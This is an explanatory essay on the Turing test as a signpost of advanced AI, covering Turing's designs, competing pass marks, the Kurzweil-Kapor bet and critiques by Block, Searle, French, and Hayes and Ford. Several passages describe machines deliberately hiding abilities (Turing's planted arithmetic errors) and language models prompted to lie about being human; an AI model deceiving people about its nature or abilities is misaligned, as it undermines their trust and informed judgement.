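# The Turing test as a sign that advanced AI is near, and why false claims of passing come first

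## The imitation game and what counts as passing it

In the Turing test, a human judge converses by text with hidden parties and tries to tell the machine from the person. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950, calling it the imitation game. For decades afterwards, people treated a pass as the sign that human-level AI had arrived. The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared that view and also predicted that false claims of passing would come before a real one. Language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, have now passed several versions of the test in controlled experiments.

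Some of the disagreement about the Turing test is philosophical, but a surprising amount is about the rules. Turing's paper describes the game in more than one way, leaves out details that an experimenter needs, and makes a numerical forecast that many readers have taken for the pass mark.

### Turing's 1950 game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing begins with a party game that involves no machine. A man and a woman sit in a separate room from a judge (Turing's "interrogator"), who knows them only as X and Y. The judge questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. Everybody types, so the judge can't hear their voices. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. If asked about his hair, for example, he might claim that the longest strands are nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought that her best strategy was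 probably to tell the truth, but she can't prove that she is doing so, because the man can also type that he is the real woman and that the judge should ignore the other player.

Turing then has a machine take the man's place, and asks whether the judge will "decide wrongly as often" as when the game is played between a man and a woman. He proposes this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss.

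Some scholars read Turing's description literally, as a computer pretending to be a woman. But later in the paper Turing has a man play the woman's part as well. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers, concludes that the machine only has to pass for a human being. On his reading, the purpose of the man-woman game is to supply the error rate that the machine has to match. The usual modern set-up, called the three-party test, matches Copeland's description. The judge questions two hidden witnesses side by side, one human and one machine, and must pick the human.

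Turing's scoring rule compares the machine with men playing the same game. Suppose that judges play 100 games with men and women and get 40 of them wrong. If a machine then takes the man's place for another 100 games and the judges again get 40 wrong, it has done as well as the men did. If the men had caused only 15 errors, the machine would have to cause only 15 to match them. The standard depends on how well the men deceive the judges, and Turing attached no percentage to it. Almost nobody scores the test this way. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reviewed past experiments and found none that had followed Turing's original instructions.

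The judge may ask about nearly anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for half a minute and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose because perfect accuracy would expose it, so from the beginning, playing well has partly meant hiding what the machine can do.

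Turing also saw that the game is unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass for a computer would fail if he were asked to do a long sum, and a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking while being nothing like a person in conversation. Turing thought this objection was strong but accepted it, because it applies only to machines that fail. A failure therefore tells us much less than a pass about whether a machine thinks. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, writes that for Turing, doing well in the game was sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so he was not defining the word.

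The 1950 paper lacks a protocol. As Proudfoot notes, Turing fixed neither the length of a game nor the number of games. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, thinks this is because Turing was presenting a thought experiment about what digital computers could in principle do. The text offers good support for this view. Turing himself asks why nobody should run the experiment straight away, and replies that his question concerns imaginable computers, not the ones then available. Later experimenters had to devise their own protocols, which varied.

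### The forecast that became a pass mark

The paper's best-known number comes from a prediction Turing makes several sections after describing the game, before he answers his critics. He writes that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) will play so well that an average judge will have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

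Turing's 70% figure was part of a forecast of how far the technology would have come by about 2000, and it did not set a pass mark. But if judges are right 70% of the time, they are wrong 30% of the time, so the forecast is easily turned into a rule that a machine passes once it fools 30% of its judges. In 2014, organisers claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed because it fooled 33% of its judges. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) also separates the prediction from the criterion for passing. It treats the five minutes and the 70% as part of the prediction, and the comparison with the man-woman game as the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings of the test, which Turing happened to fix for one prediction.

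The 30% reading has some basis. Gonçalves quotes a later passage where Turing says the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described." So Turing did have a five-minute experiment in mind, and it is fair to ask whether a machine has met his forecast. Meeting it would show that he was right about the pace of progress, but not that judges can no longer tell the machine from a person.

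In a three-party test, the usual score is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. If judges pick the machine in 30 of 100 games, the win rate is 30%, as Turing forecast, and the judges are right 70 times. A judge who tossed a coin would be right about 50 times, and would score between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. Seventy is far outside that range, so these judges can clearly detect the machine. A win rate of 45% over 100 games would not show that they can, because coin-tossing often produces it. A win rate of 65% would mean that judges find the machine more convincing than the actual person, a result Turing never discussed.

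This leaves at least three pass marks in use: 30%, 50%, and the win rate of human impostors in the man-woman game. A machine that wins 35% of the time passes by the first mark but not the second. Applying the third requires running the man-woman game first.

### The jury of 1952

Two years later Turing changed the design in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the mathematician Max Newman. He proposed a jury whose members "should not be expert about machines." They question a single hidden witness, and the machine passes if a "considerable proportion" of them believe that it is a man. He gave no figure for that proportion either. Each jury has to judge many times, and sometimes the witness really is a man. Otherwise, Turing said, jurors could answer "It must be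 a machine" every time without thinking.

This is the two-party test: one judge, one witness, and a verdict of human or machine.

Turing deliberately insisted on ordinary judges. Gonçalves traces this choice to Turing's 1948 remark that we are little tempted to see intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain or predict. On this account, experts would be biased against the machine. So a machine can pass Turing's test and still be easily exposed by someone who knows where such machines go wrong.

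Turing allowed the machine to wait before answering and to make spelling mistakes. Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, interprets this as allowing it even to pose as a foreigner with a weak grasp of the local culture. Gonçalves argues that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. He cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it a "gross form of cheating" to educate a machine so that it develops a structure its makers had chosen in advance. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Proudfoot's concerns what the machine does during the game and Gonçalves's concerns how it became able to do it. Still, Gonçalves goes further than Turing, who wrote without reservation in his 1950 paper of a machine "programmed for playing the game." The dispute matters for modern experiments, in which researchers often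 give a language model a persona prompt, meaning written instructions about what kind of person to play.

The broadcast also contains a much more cautious forecast. Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed, saying "at least 100 years, I should say," which means 2052 or later. Copeland takes the two forecasts to be about different levels of success, with five minutes and a 30% error rate as the easier one. This seems right, and it is further evidence that Turing did not regard the easier level as the final goal.

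### Why one witness or two can change the verdict

A two-party test and a three-party test can give different results for the same machine, even when the judges are equally perceptive. In the two-party test, the judge has to decide how humanlike a witness must seem to pass, and people use different thresholds. In the three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one witness is a machine and only has to compare the two.

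After each conversation in this invented example, the judge has an impression of how human the witness seemed. Real people seem somewhat more human than the machine on average, but the impressions vary a good deal and overlap. Two judges are equally good at detecting the difference, but one is trusting and the other suspicious.

| | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-party test: verdicts of "human" on the machine | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
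| Two-party test: verdicts of "human" on real people | 85 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Three-party test: win rate of the machine | 29% | 29% |

The figures assume that impressions follow bell curves of equal width. The second row shows that the suspicious judge doubts real people too. Anyone who looks only at the first row will miss this and report that the machine passed with one judge and failed badly with the other. In the three-party test, the judges' temperaments don't affect the result, and both can usually tell the machine from the person.

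Judges in actual tests have tended to suspect that they are talking to a machine. In his introduction to the broadcast by Turing and colleagues, Copeland reports that judges at the January 2000 Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest run as a two-party test, mistook a human for a computer ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. In ten interviews involving an older program, PARRY, judges made five mistakes, and in four of them they took a person for the machine. These samples are tiny, and the Loebner judges may only have avoided mistaking computers for humans because the programs were bad. It is harder to explain why they mistook humans for computers. Copeland concludes that the two-party test is biased against machines and that the 1950 design is better.

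*A Rigorous Turing Test* also favors the three-party design, but for nearly the opposite reason, because it considers that version more challenging for the machine. Both reasons can be right, since the two-party test is harder for the machine when judges are suspicious and easier when they are trusting. In a five-minute three-party game, the judge also has to divide the time between two witnesses, so the machine faces less questioning than it would alone. A two-party result therefore means little without the rate at which the same judges accepted real people, and a three-party result means more if the judges had time to question both witnesses thoroughly.

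### A pass as a signpost

Proudfoot describes an "inductive view", which she traces to the philosopher James Moor in 1976. On this view, success in the game is evidence that the machine imitates or even duplicates the relevant features of a thinking brain. People who worry about the future of AI want instead to use the test to estimate when advanced AI will arrive.

A signpost is an observable event that should change our estimate of how near advanced AI is, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. An event is informative to the extent that it is likelier if advanced AI is near than if it is far. Swallows are a decent sign of spring because they are rare in January. Sparrows are no sign of anything, because they are there all year. To judge whether a pass is a swallow or a sparrow, imagine one world in which advanced AI is five years away and another in which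 it is fifty years away, and ask how often a machine would pass in each. If passes are common in the first world and rare in the second, then seeing one should shift our estimate a long way. If they are about equally common in both, it should hardly shift at all, however impressive the conversation. (The same comparison works with numbers.)

The pass mark affects whether passing the Turing test is evidence that advanced AI is near. A simple program can sometimes fool 30% of a few untrained judges for five minutes, whether advanced AI is near or far off. Matching a human witness over hundreds of long games is much harder, so doing that could at least be some evidence. But the public hears about passes through reports, which can appear even when no machine has come close to passing.

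Even when a machine has passed a hard test, people disagree about what that shows. Some think a pass marks the arrival of human-level AI, because unrestricted conversation can draw on anything a human mind can do. Others think it shows only that a machine can converse like a human. A third view is that a pass is a poor warning of advanced AI, whatever it shows about the machine, because it may come much too early or much too late.

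## The view that a credible pass marks human-level AI

People who think a pass would mark the arrival of human-level AI rely mainly on the fact that a judge in the imitation game can ask about anything. They argue that if the judge can switch without warning from poetry to arithmetic to family quarrels, nobody can prepare a machine for the questions, and it will need something like the abilities people use to answer them. The claim applies only to credible passes, meaning passes in tests hard enough that a machine judges could tell from a person would probably have failed.

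### Turing's argument from open questioning

Turing thought that question and answer could bring in almost any of the "fields of human endeavour." He deliberately excluded whatever typing can't show, so the argument that a pass marks human-level AI covers only intellectual abilities. A witness may boast about its strength or looks, but the judge can't demand a demonstration, so the game doesn't penalise a machine for lacking either.

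A credible pass would also require answering follow-up questions, which an encyclopedia can't do despite its breadth. Turing's best example of such questioning is his reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing imagined an oral examination on the sonnet. He pointed out that examiners already use such examinations to discover whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion."

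The sonnet in Turing's example opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The judge asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The judge suggests that "a winter's day" would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The witness then agrees that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's genial hero, is a little reminiscent of Christmas. The judge points out that Christmas is a winter's day and says Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness doubts that the judge is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one and Christmas is special.

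To give these answers, the witness has to know about metre, what people find flattering, and a character in a novel, and has to notice that the judge has switched to an untypical case. Nobody could have stored all this along with the poem. A machine that merely played a recording of a sonnet, the sort of "easy contrivance" Turing took Jefferson to have in mind, could not answer the first follow-up question.

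A machine couldn't practically pass the test by storing a reply for every possible conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2014 calculation by McDermott that a table covering 50 exchanges would need about 10<sup>22,278</sup> entries, which wouldn't fit in a space much larger than the observable universe. The Encyclopedia acknowledges, however, that there may be other ways to simulate intelligence without having it.

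Open questioning also has to go on long enough. Suppose a machine has gaps covering 10% of what a judge might ask, the questions fall at random, and any question in a gap exposes it. The machine then gets through 8 questions 43% of the time, but through 50 only about once in 200 attempts. If the gaps cover just 1% of the possible questions, it gets through 50 of them 60% of the time. Real judges can expose a machine sooner by looking for gaps instead of asking at random. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport 2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing." Turing's argument depends on the probing, because a machine with very large gaps can still get through a pleasant chat about the weather.

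### Kurzweil's argument and the 2029 date

*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) gives both sides of a $20,000 wager, now called the Long Bet, on whether a machine will pass a strict Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil bet that one will, against Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur.

Kurzweil thinks written language can represent human thought at its full level. People jump easily from one subject to another, so a competent judge can quickly cover general knowledge, current events, the witness's past and how things feel to it. Conversation is therefore a broader test than chess. When Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, found the computer Deep Blue's play indistinguishable from a human master's, Kurzweil took this to show human-level intelligence at chess. He concludes that a machine could not pass a properly designed Turing test by using tricks or any method simpler than those behind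 human intelligence.

Even if language can express any human thought, so that a judge can ask about anything, it doesn't follow that only human-level intelligence can produce convincing answers. Kurzweil offers this conclusion as his view, without a proof. He treats the test as a measure of performance, not consciousness, and he thinks that no objective test of subjective experience can avoid philosophical assumptions. Twelve years later, in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) dismissed the Eugene Goostman claim but still maintained that the test, "with the right rules," was the right assessment of human-level intelligence.

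His date came from two estimates, one for hardware and one for software. For hardware, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion operations per second for a human brain. He expected silicon chips to reach that before 2020. Software was the harder problem, and he expected engineers to solve it by working out the brain's methods and copying them. By his count, scientists had already done this for about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record how neurons connect. The finished machine would still have to be taught, but it could read far faster than a child.

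Kurzweil had first named 2029 in a 1999 book. He recalls that AI experts at a Stanford conference soon afterwards mostly expected a pass to take hundreds of years, if it ever came. By a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth, he says, the consensus had fallen to 25 to 50 years. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his forecast of a pass by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans."

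The inference from passing the test to human-level AI looked safer when he expected engineers to copy the brain's methods region by region. A copy that could hold a conversation would probably have had the other human abilities too, because it would have worked the way the brain does. Developers instead trained language models mainly on text, so that reasoning doesn't apply when a language model passes, and the conclusion has to rest on open questioning alone.

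### Kapor's case for betting against it

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) agrees that the test covers an enormous range. He can imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because those depend on recalling facts. He thinks a machine is much less likely to match people at connecting things in new ways.

His main argument is that a machine would lack human experience. People have bodies and deal constantly with their surroundings. Their feelings shape what they can think, and their memories of all this make up much of who they are. A machine would have to talk convincingly about such experience, without having had any, to a "smart judge bent on exposing it." Such a judge might ask the witness how it carries a sleeping child upstairs without waking her, and then how it gets through the door while holding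 her.

Kapor also doubted that a machine could get this knowledge by reading. Much of what people know about physical and emotional experience is tacit, so they can't fully put it into words and never write it down. A machine that had scanned a whole library would know a great deal but still have odd gaps in its knowledge, which a judge would find.

In *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, Kurzweil (2002) conceded that emotion is at least as basic as cognition, and he called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. But he expected machines to have real or virtual bodies and to learn by interacting with people. He also thought a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass, because it must defend an invented past while the human witness only has to remember a real one. This probably overstates the difficulty, since a competent con man can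 keep up a false history for years without being more intelligent overall than the people he deceives.

Under the terms of the bet, which Kurzweil drew up in consultation with Kapor, a computer demonstrates human-level intelligence if judges can't reliably tell it from a human in hours of interviews. Nothing in the exchange suggests that this would be easy. Kapor bet that no computer would pass, but his essay doesn't contest that a pass would show human-level intelligence.

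Other sceptics about the date have agreed about what a pass would mean. In 2014 an AI researcher writing in The Conversation accepted that the test doesn't check whether a machine can engage with the physical world, but thought a genuine pass would still be enough to launch the Singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve at a runaway pace. The researcher also thought 500 years was a more reasonable estimate than 2029 for a project to model the human brain.

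Language models are close to the library-scanning machine that Kapor expected judges to catch, so if one passes a strict test, he was wrong about something. Perhaps people write down more of their tacit knowledge than he supposed, and a model can recover it from billions of pages. In that case, a pass means roughly what he and Kurzweil took it to mean. Or perhaps the model still lacks some of that knowledge and judges can't detect the gaps in a typed conversation, in which case a pass is much weaker evidence of human-level ability.

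### Why a failure proves little

Turing treated a pass as sufficient but not necessary for thinking, and this view treats it the same way for human-level intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a machine that refuses, on moral grounds, to lie. If the judge asks whether it is a machine, it says yes and fails, however intelligent it is. Real chatbots have been ruled out for the same reason. When choosing one for its experiment, *A Rigorous Turing Test* rejected any that admitted to being a bot. A long run of failures is therefore weak evidence that advanced AI is far off, because developers may have built highly capable systems that don't pretend to be human.

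Views differ on how firmly a pass establishes intelligence. In his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), Dennett writes that Turing wanted a "conversation-stopper," a test so demanding that anything that passed it would surely be a thinker. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, describes an overwhelming sense that only "orneriness" would lead us to deny intelligence to a machine that had passed a full-fledged test. He tries to reconcile this sense with the standard opinion among philosophers that a pass can't be sufficient for intelligence.

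A more modest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia defends, treats each pass as evidence of intelligence. The evidence gets stronger as the sessions become longer and more numerous and the judges more skilled, and later failures can overturn it. Forecasters need only this version. Even if an unintelligent machine might conceivably pass, a credible pass would be strong evidence that advanced AI is near, provided that such machines would very rarely pass a hard test.

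The August 2026 version of *A Rigorous Turing Test*, by Sharon Temtsin, David Kaber, Diane Proudfoot and Christoph Bartneck, takes this more modest position. Its subtitle calls a rigorous test "a foundation for evaluating artificial general intelligence." Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The researchers regard a pass as evidence of human-like intelligence and as a marker for AGI in business and law, where the definition can be worth a lot of money. They cite Microsoft and OpenAI's disagreement over what the term means in their $13 billion contract. They also call existing claims of passing premature, partly because judges in their own experiment almost always identified the language model.

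Most of their paper concerns how to run the test properly, and much less of it covers why a pass would indicate general ability. Following Turing's instructions closely lets researchers compare a machine with the standard he set, but it cannot show whether that standard is a good measure of AGI.

### What else a passing machine should be able to do

If a credible pass marks human-level AI, a machine that passes should also have the other intellectual abilities of an educated adult. The philosopher Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that success in one game can't establish this. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that conversation draws on memory, arithmetic, the rules of games and some grasp of politics, all of which are useful elsewhere. It argues that a machine could not conceivably be startlingly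 good at the game without a wide range of other abilities.

That is a good reply to Gunderson, but a wide range is still less than the full range. A better check is to give the passing machine some work. It could learn an unfamiliar board game from a page of rules, find the mistake in a household budget, or organise a conference for 200 people and keep the plan intact for a month while speakers cancel. An educated adult can do all of these tolerably well. The conference is the most revealing, because even a two-hour interview contains nothing like a month of keeping track. (Carpentry would be an unfair test, since Turing excluded physical skills from the start.)

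The prediction covers only some of what people now call AGI. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil recalled predicting in 1999 that a machine would pass the test and that AGI would arrive, both by 2029. He described AGI as a computer that can do anything a human can. According to JD Supra, his 2024 book sets the standard for AGI at the highest human level in every field, which no single person has reached. A machine could match an educated adult and still fall far short of that standard.

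Some recent writers who believe that human-level AI has arrived put much less weight on the test. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes, but relies on several tiers of evidence. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the scheme, "Turing-test level" is the lowest tier and requires only basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier above it includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and current models meet both. Adequate conversation is a far lower bar than the one Kapor and Kurzweil argued over, so claims of reaching Turing-test level can describe very different achievements.

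If a machine passes and then can't do the budget or the conference, defenders of the view can reply that the test must have been too easy. Sometimes they will be right, but if they say it after every disappointing pass, no result could count against the view. They can avoid this by settling the rules before anyone knows the result, as Kapor and Kurzweil did in 2002.

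## The view that a pass shows humanlike conversation and little more

People who think a pass would mark human-level AI assume that a machine needs a wide range of abilities to get through open questioning. Some philosophers deny this, because they can describe machines that would converse perfectly without thinking. Other critics are more concerned about the judges, who are looking for signs of a human being and may not learn much else about the machine.

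### A machine that looks up its replies

The table of stored replies that wouldn't fit in the universe comes from a serious philosophical argument. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy mentioned such a machine in 1956, and the philosopher Ned Block described it in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. He thought two systems might respond identically to everything anyone could say to them, even if only one was intelligent.

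Block started by making the test as demanding as he could. Human judges are sometimes gullible, and they might reject an intelligent machine because its style revealed that it was a machine. So he dropped the judge's verdict and imagined a machine that replies sensibly to anything a person might type in an hour.

To build it, a large team of programmers writes out every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. For consistency, they might write whatever Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

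The judge gets sensible and perhaps witty replies throughout, but all the machine has done is search a list. Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster." If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they tell us nothing about how well he plays chess. (The trick works on Turing tests too. Shieber gives a six-line program that talks to two judges at once and simply forwards each judge's messages to the other.)

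The list gets out of hand almost immediately. Block assumes, arbitrarily by his own account, that English has 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences then gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possibilities. The programmers can save a lot of space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point, but the number of replies still explodes:

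| Remarks by the judge | Replies the machine must store |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 2 | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 3 | 10<sup>45</sup> |
| 8 | 10<sup>120</sup> |

If each reply takes up about 100 bytes, a single remark requires 100 petabytes, which a big data centre could store. Two remarks require a million billion such data centres. By the eighth remark, the machine needs as many replies as there are bits that the universe could hold, according to an estimate Shieber cites.

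Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample can refute a definition. He also speculated that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole list could fit into a space the size of a human head.

Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible and asks whether a physically possible one could pass. A judge who picks conversations at random learns something about how the machine would handle the rest, much as a pollster learns about people who were not polled. If a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it handles at least 75 out of 100 random ones is at most about 1 in 500. For 750 out of 1,000, the chance is around 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. A machine that keeps passing therefore almost certainly has a general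 ability to converse, including about things nobody asked.

Shieber then works out how long a conversation must be before no table could cover it. He assumes the universe can store at most 10<sup>200</sup> bits, a deliberately generous limit. That is roughly 2<sup>670</sup>, and English carries about five bits of information per word, so about 140 words are enough, which people can say in under a minute. If the limit is too low by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>, the answer only rises to about 800 words. Infinitely divisible matter wouldn't allow a big enough table either, because in current physics a region's surface area limits the information it can hold.

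The same arithmetic shows that a language model can't be a table of every possible conversation. Llama-3.1-405B, which has passed a three-party test, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At 16 bits each, they come to about 6.5 trillion bits. By Shieber's measure, that would cover every possible remark only up to eight or nine words, which is much shorter than a five-minute chat.

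Shieber says he has defeated Block's argument but has not proved that a pass shows intelligence. His argument also depends on questions being chosen at random, which real judges don't do. Many will ask where the witness lives or what it did at the weekend, and a developer can prepare a machine for those questions. Block suggested combining a fairly small set of stored conversations with conversational tricks, since real people get bored, ramble and misread questions. Such a machine couldn't answer everything, but for a while it might do as well as most people. The lookup argument is therefore a fair reason to be suspicious of a pass in a short, friendly test, but a poor reason to dismiss one that held up under long, varied and hostile questioning.

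### Symbols without understanding

Block's argument concerned one unusually stupid program, but the philosopher John Searle's applies to all programs. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains and Programs* that running a program is never enough by itself to give a system intentionality, meaning thoughts that are about something.

Searle imagined a man who speaks English but no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules to match the symbols by shape and sends back other symbols, which are correct answers. In a later summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle wrote that the man passes the Turing test for understanding Chinese but "does not understand a word of Chinese." Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't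 understand Chinese either, because it has nothing the man lacks.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers are still arguing about this. Shieber calls Searle's starting point "too woolly to argue against." Even Block, who agrees that a machine could converse without intelligence, thinks some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, depending on whether their internal states affect one another the way ours do.

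The dispute over whether Searle's room understands hardly matters for estimating how near advanced AI is. Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If customers sent in questions about their taxes, they would get correct advice whether or not the room understood it. Understanding matters a great deal to whether a machine has a mind. If some kind of intellectual work also required understanding, a room without it would do that work badly, and people could discover this by testing the room on that work.

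Block's argument has more practical relevance because how a machine passes the test can affect what else we should expect from it. A machine that only retrieves stored replies can't do anything its programmers didn't anticipate.

### Questions that only a human could answer

The psychologist Robert French, by contrast, accepted in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that any machine able to pass would be intelligent. He objected that only something that had lived a human life could pass, so the test would reject every other kind of intelligence.

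French based this on what he called subcognitive questions, which probe associations that people form without noticing. A judge might ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star. English speakers tend to rate these made-up words similarly because the sounds remind them of other words. The judge can poll people beforehand and then check which witness's ratings differ most from theirs. French thought a machine could acquire the right associations only by living in the world as humans do.

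He illustrated the problem with an island where seagulls are the only things the inhabitants are sure can fly. The island's philosophers can't agree on a definition of flight, so they decide that a machine flies if they can't distinguish it from a seagull. Anything that passes this test does fly, but so do helicopters and bats, which would fail it.

In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), French added that typed questions can reveal even physical differences between the witnesses. He concluded that the Turing test was not a reasonable test of general machine intelligence, because only a "physical, social and behavioural carbon copy" of a person could pass it.

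Turney (2001), a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, replied that a computer without a body could answer subcognitive questions by using statistics from a very large collection of text. People who associate two things tend to mention them together in writing, so a program can detect the association by counting how often that happens.

Language models have done roughly what Turney proposed, on an enormous scale, and the passes by some of them are strong evidence against French's prediction. Those passes don't refute it completely, because few judges bring polled ratings to the test. Some kinds of experience may also be hard to learn from text. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes an earlier test in which a language model had to pass as a rock climber. It got the slang and the facts right, but it couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the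 discipline of training.

If French is right that only a near-copy of a human could pass, passes would be very rare, and a single one would be strong evidence that advanced AI is near. Turney replies that a machine can get human associations out of text. That would make passing easier and each pass weaker evidence, since knowing that "Flugly" is a bad name for a film star won't help a machine design a bridge.

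### Flaws in the experiment

In a 1995 conference talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful," the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford treated the test as a practical experiment and thought it was a bad one.

One complaint was that the test rewards deception. A developer who wants a good score has to make the machine hide some of its abilities and lie about having had a childhood, behavior that is useless for almost any other purpose. Hayes and Ford also objected that the result depends on the judges' skill as well as the machine's, since a clever, well-informed judge might expose a machine that had fooled ten others. Gonçalves reports that they thought the test circular because nobody had defined human conversational competence except as passing it.

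Their statistical objection is especially useful for reading reports of a pass. Most experiments look for a difference, but a machine passes the Turing test when the experimenters fail to find one, which can happen for many reasons. Suppose that judges can identify the machine 60% of the time. About three times in four, an experiment with 50 games won't distinguish this from guessing at the usual 5% significance level. With 500 games, that will happen less than 1% of the time. A researcher who runs a small, sloppy test therefore has a better chance of announcing a pass than one who runs a big, careful test.

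Researchers can fix much of this by running more games and stating beforehand how small a difference they would ignore. A machine can also do better than a null result. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges picked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, when given a persona prompt, over a real person in 73% of games, significantly more often than chance.

But this isn't indistinguishability in the usual sense, because judges who pick the machine as the human so reliably must be responding to some difference between the two witnesses and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. They have an idea of how humans chat, and the machine fits it better than the human does.

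### A defence against six criticisms

Gonçalves thinks that Hayes and Ford misread Turing by looking for a practical experiment in his paper. In his November 2025 defence of the test, Gonçalves answers six common criticisms and traces most of them to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and called it a "striking form of Turing's test." According to Gonçalves, Turing asked whether a machine could learn enough to imitate human intelligence, while Weizenbaum asked how simple a program could be and still look intelligent.

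Gonçalves is most convincing about Turing himself. Critics have called the 1950 paper unserious or contradictory, partly because it describes the game in several ways. Gonçalves replies that Turing was making concessions to particular opponents. Turing had been happy to use chess as a test of machine intelligence until 1949, when Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pressed him to consider language. Even the man-woman game seems to answer Jefferson, who had imagined putting a mechanical turtle beside a real one and expected the real turtle to expose the mechanical one.

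Gonçalves also rebuts the charge that Turing didn't realise how easily machines fool people. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that people who play chess against a machine get a clear sense that their opponent is "something alive." But Turing's awareness of the problem doesn't make judges less gullible, and a test with gullible judges is still weak.

Gonçalves is less successful in answering the criticism that the test encourages trickery. He thinks Turing would have excluded machines engineered to pass, and cites Turing's hope that a machine would pick up human fallibility by learning, without special coaching. But whatever Turing intended, today's experimenters instruct language models to pretend to be people. Cameron Jones, who led the experiments in which GPT-4.5 passed, described the test to UC San Diego as "a game about lying" for the models.

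Gonçalves answers the criticism that the test is a bad benchmark by arguing that AI pioneers such as McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never planned to run it, but used it to define their field's goal. This concedes most of what the critics want, because the test's value as a definition doesn't help someone who hears that a machine has passed understand what the practical test measures.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has also criticised the goal of imitation, warning of a "Turing trap" in which machines that substitute for workers reduce those workers' bargaining power. Gonçalves points out that nineteenth-century knitting frames were already displacing textile workers, so the incentive to automate is much older than the test. This is a good defence of Turing, but it doesn't change what a pass shows.

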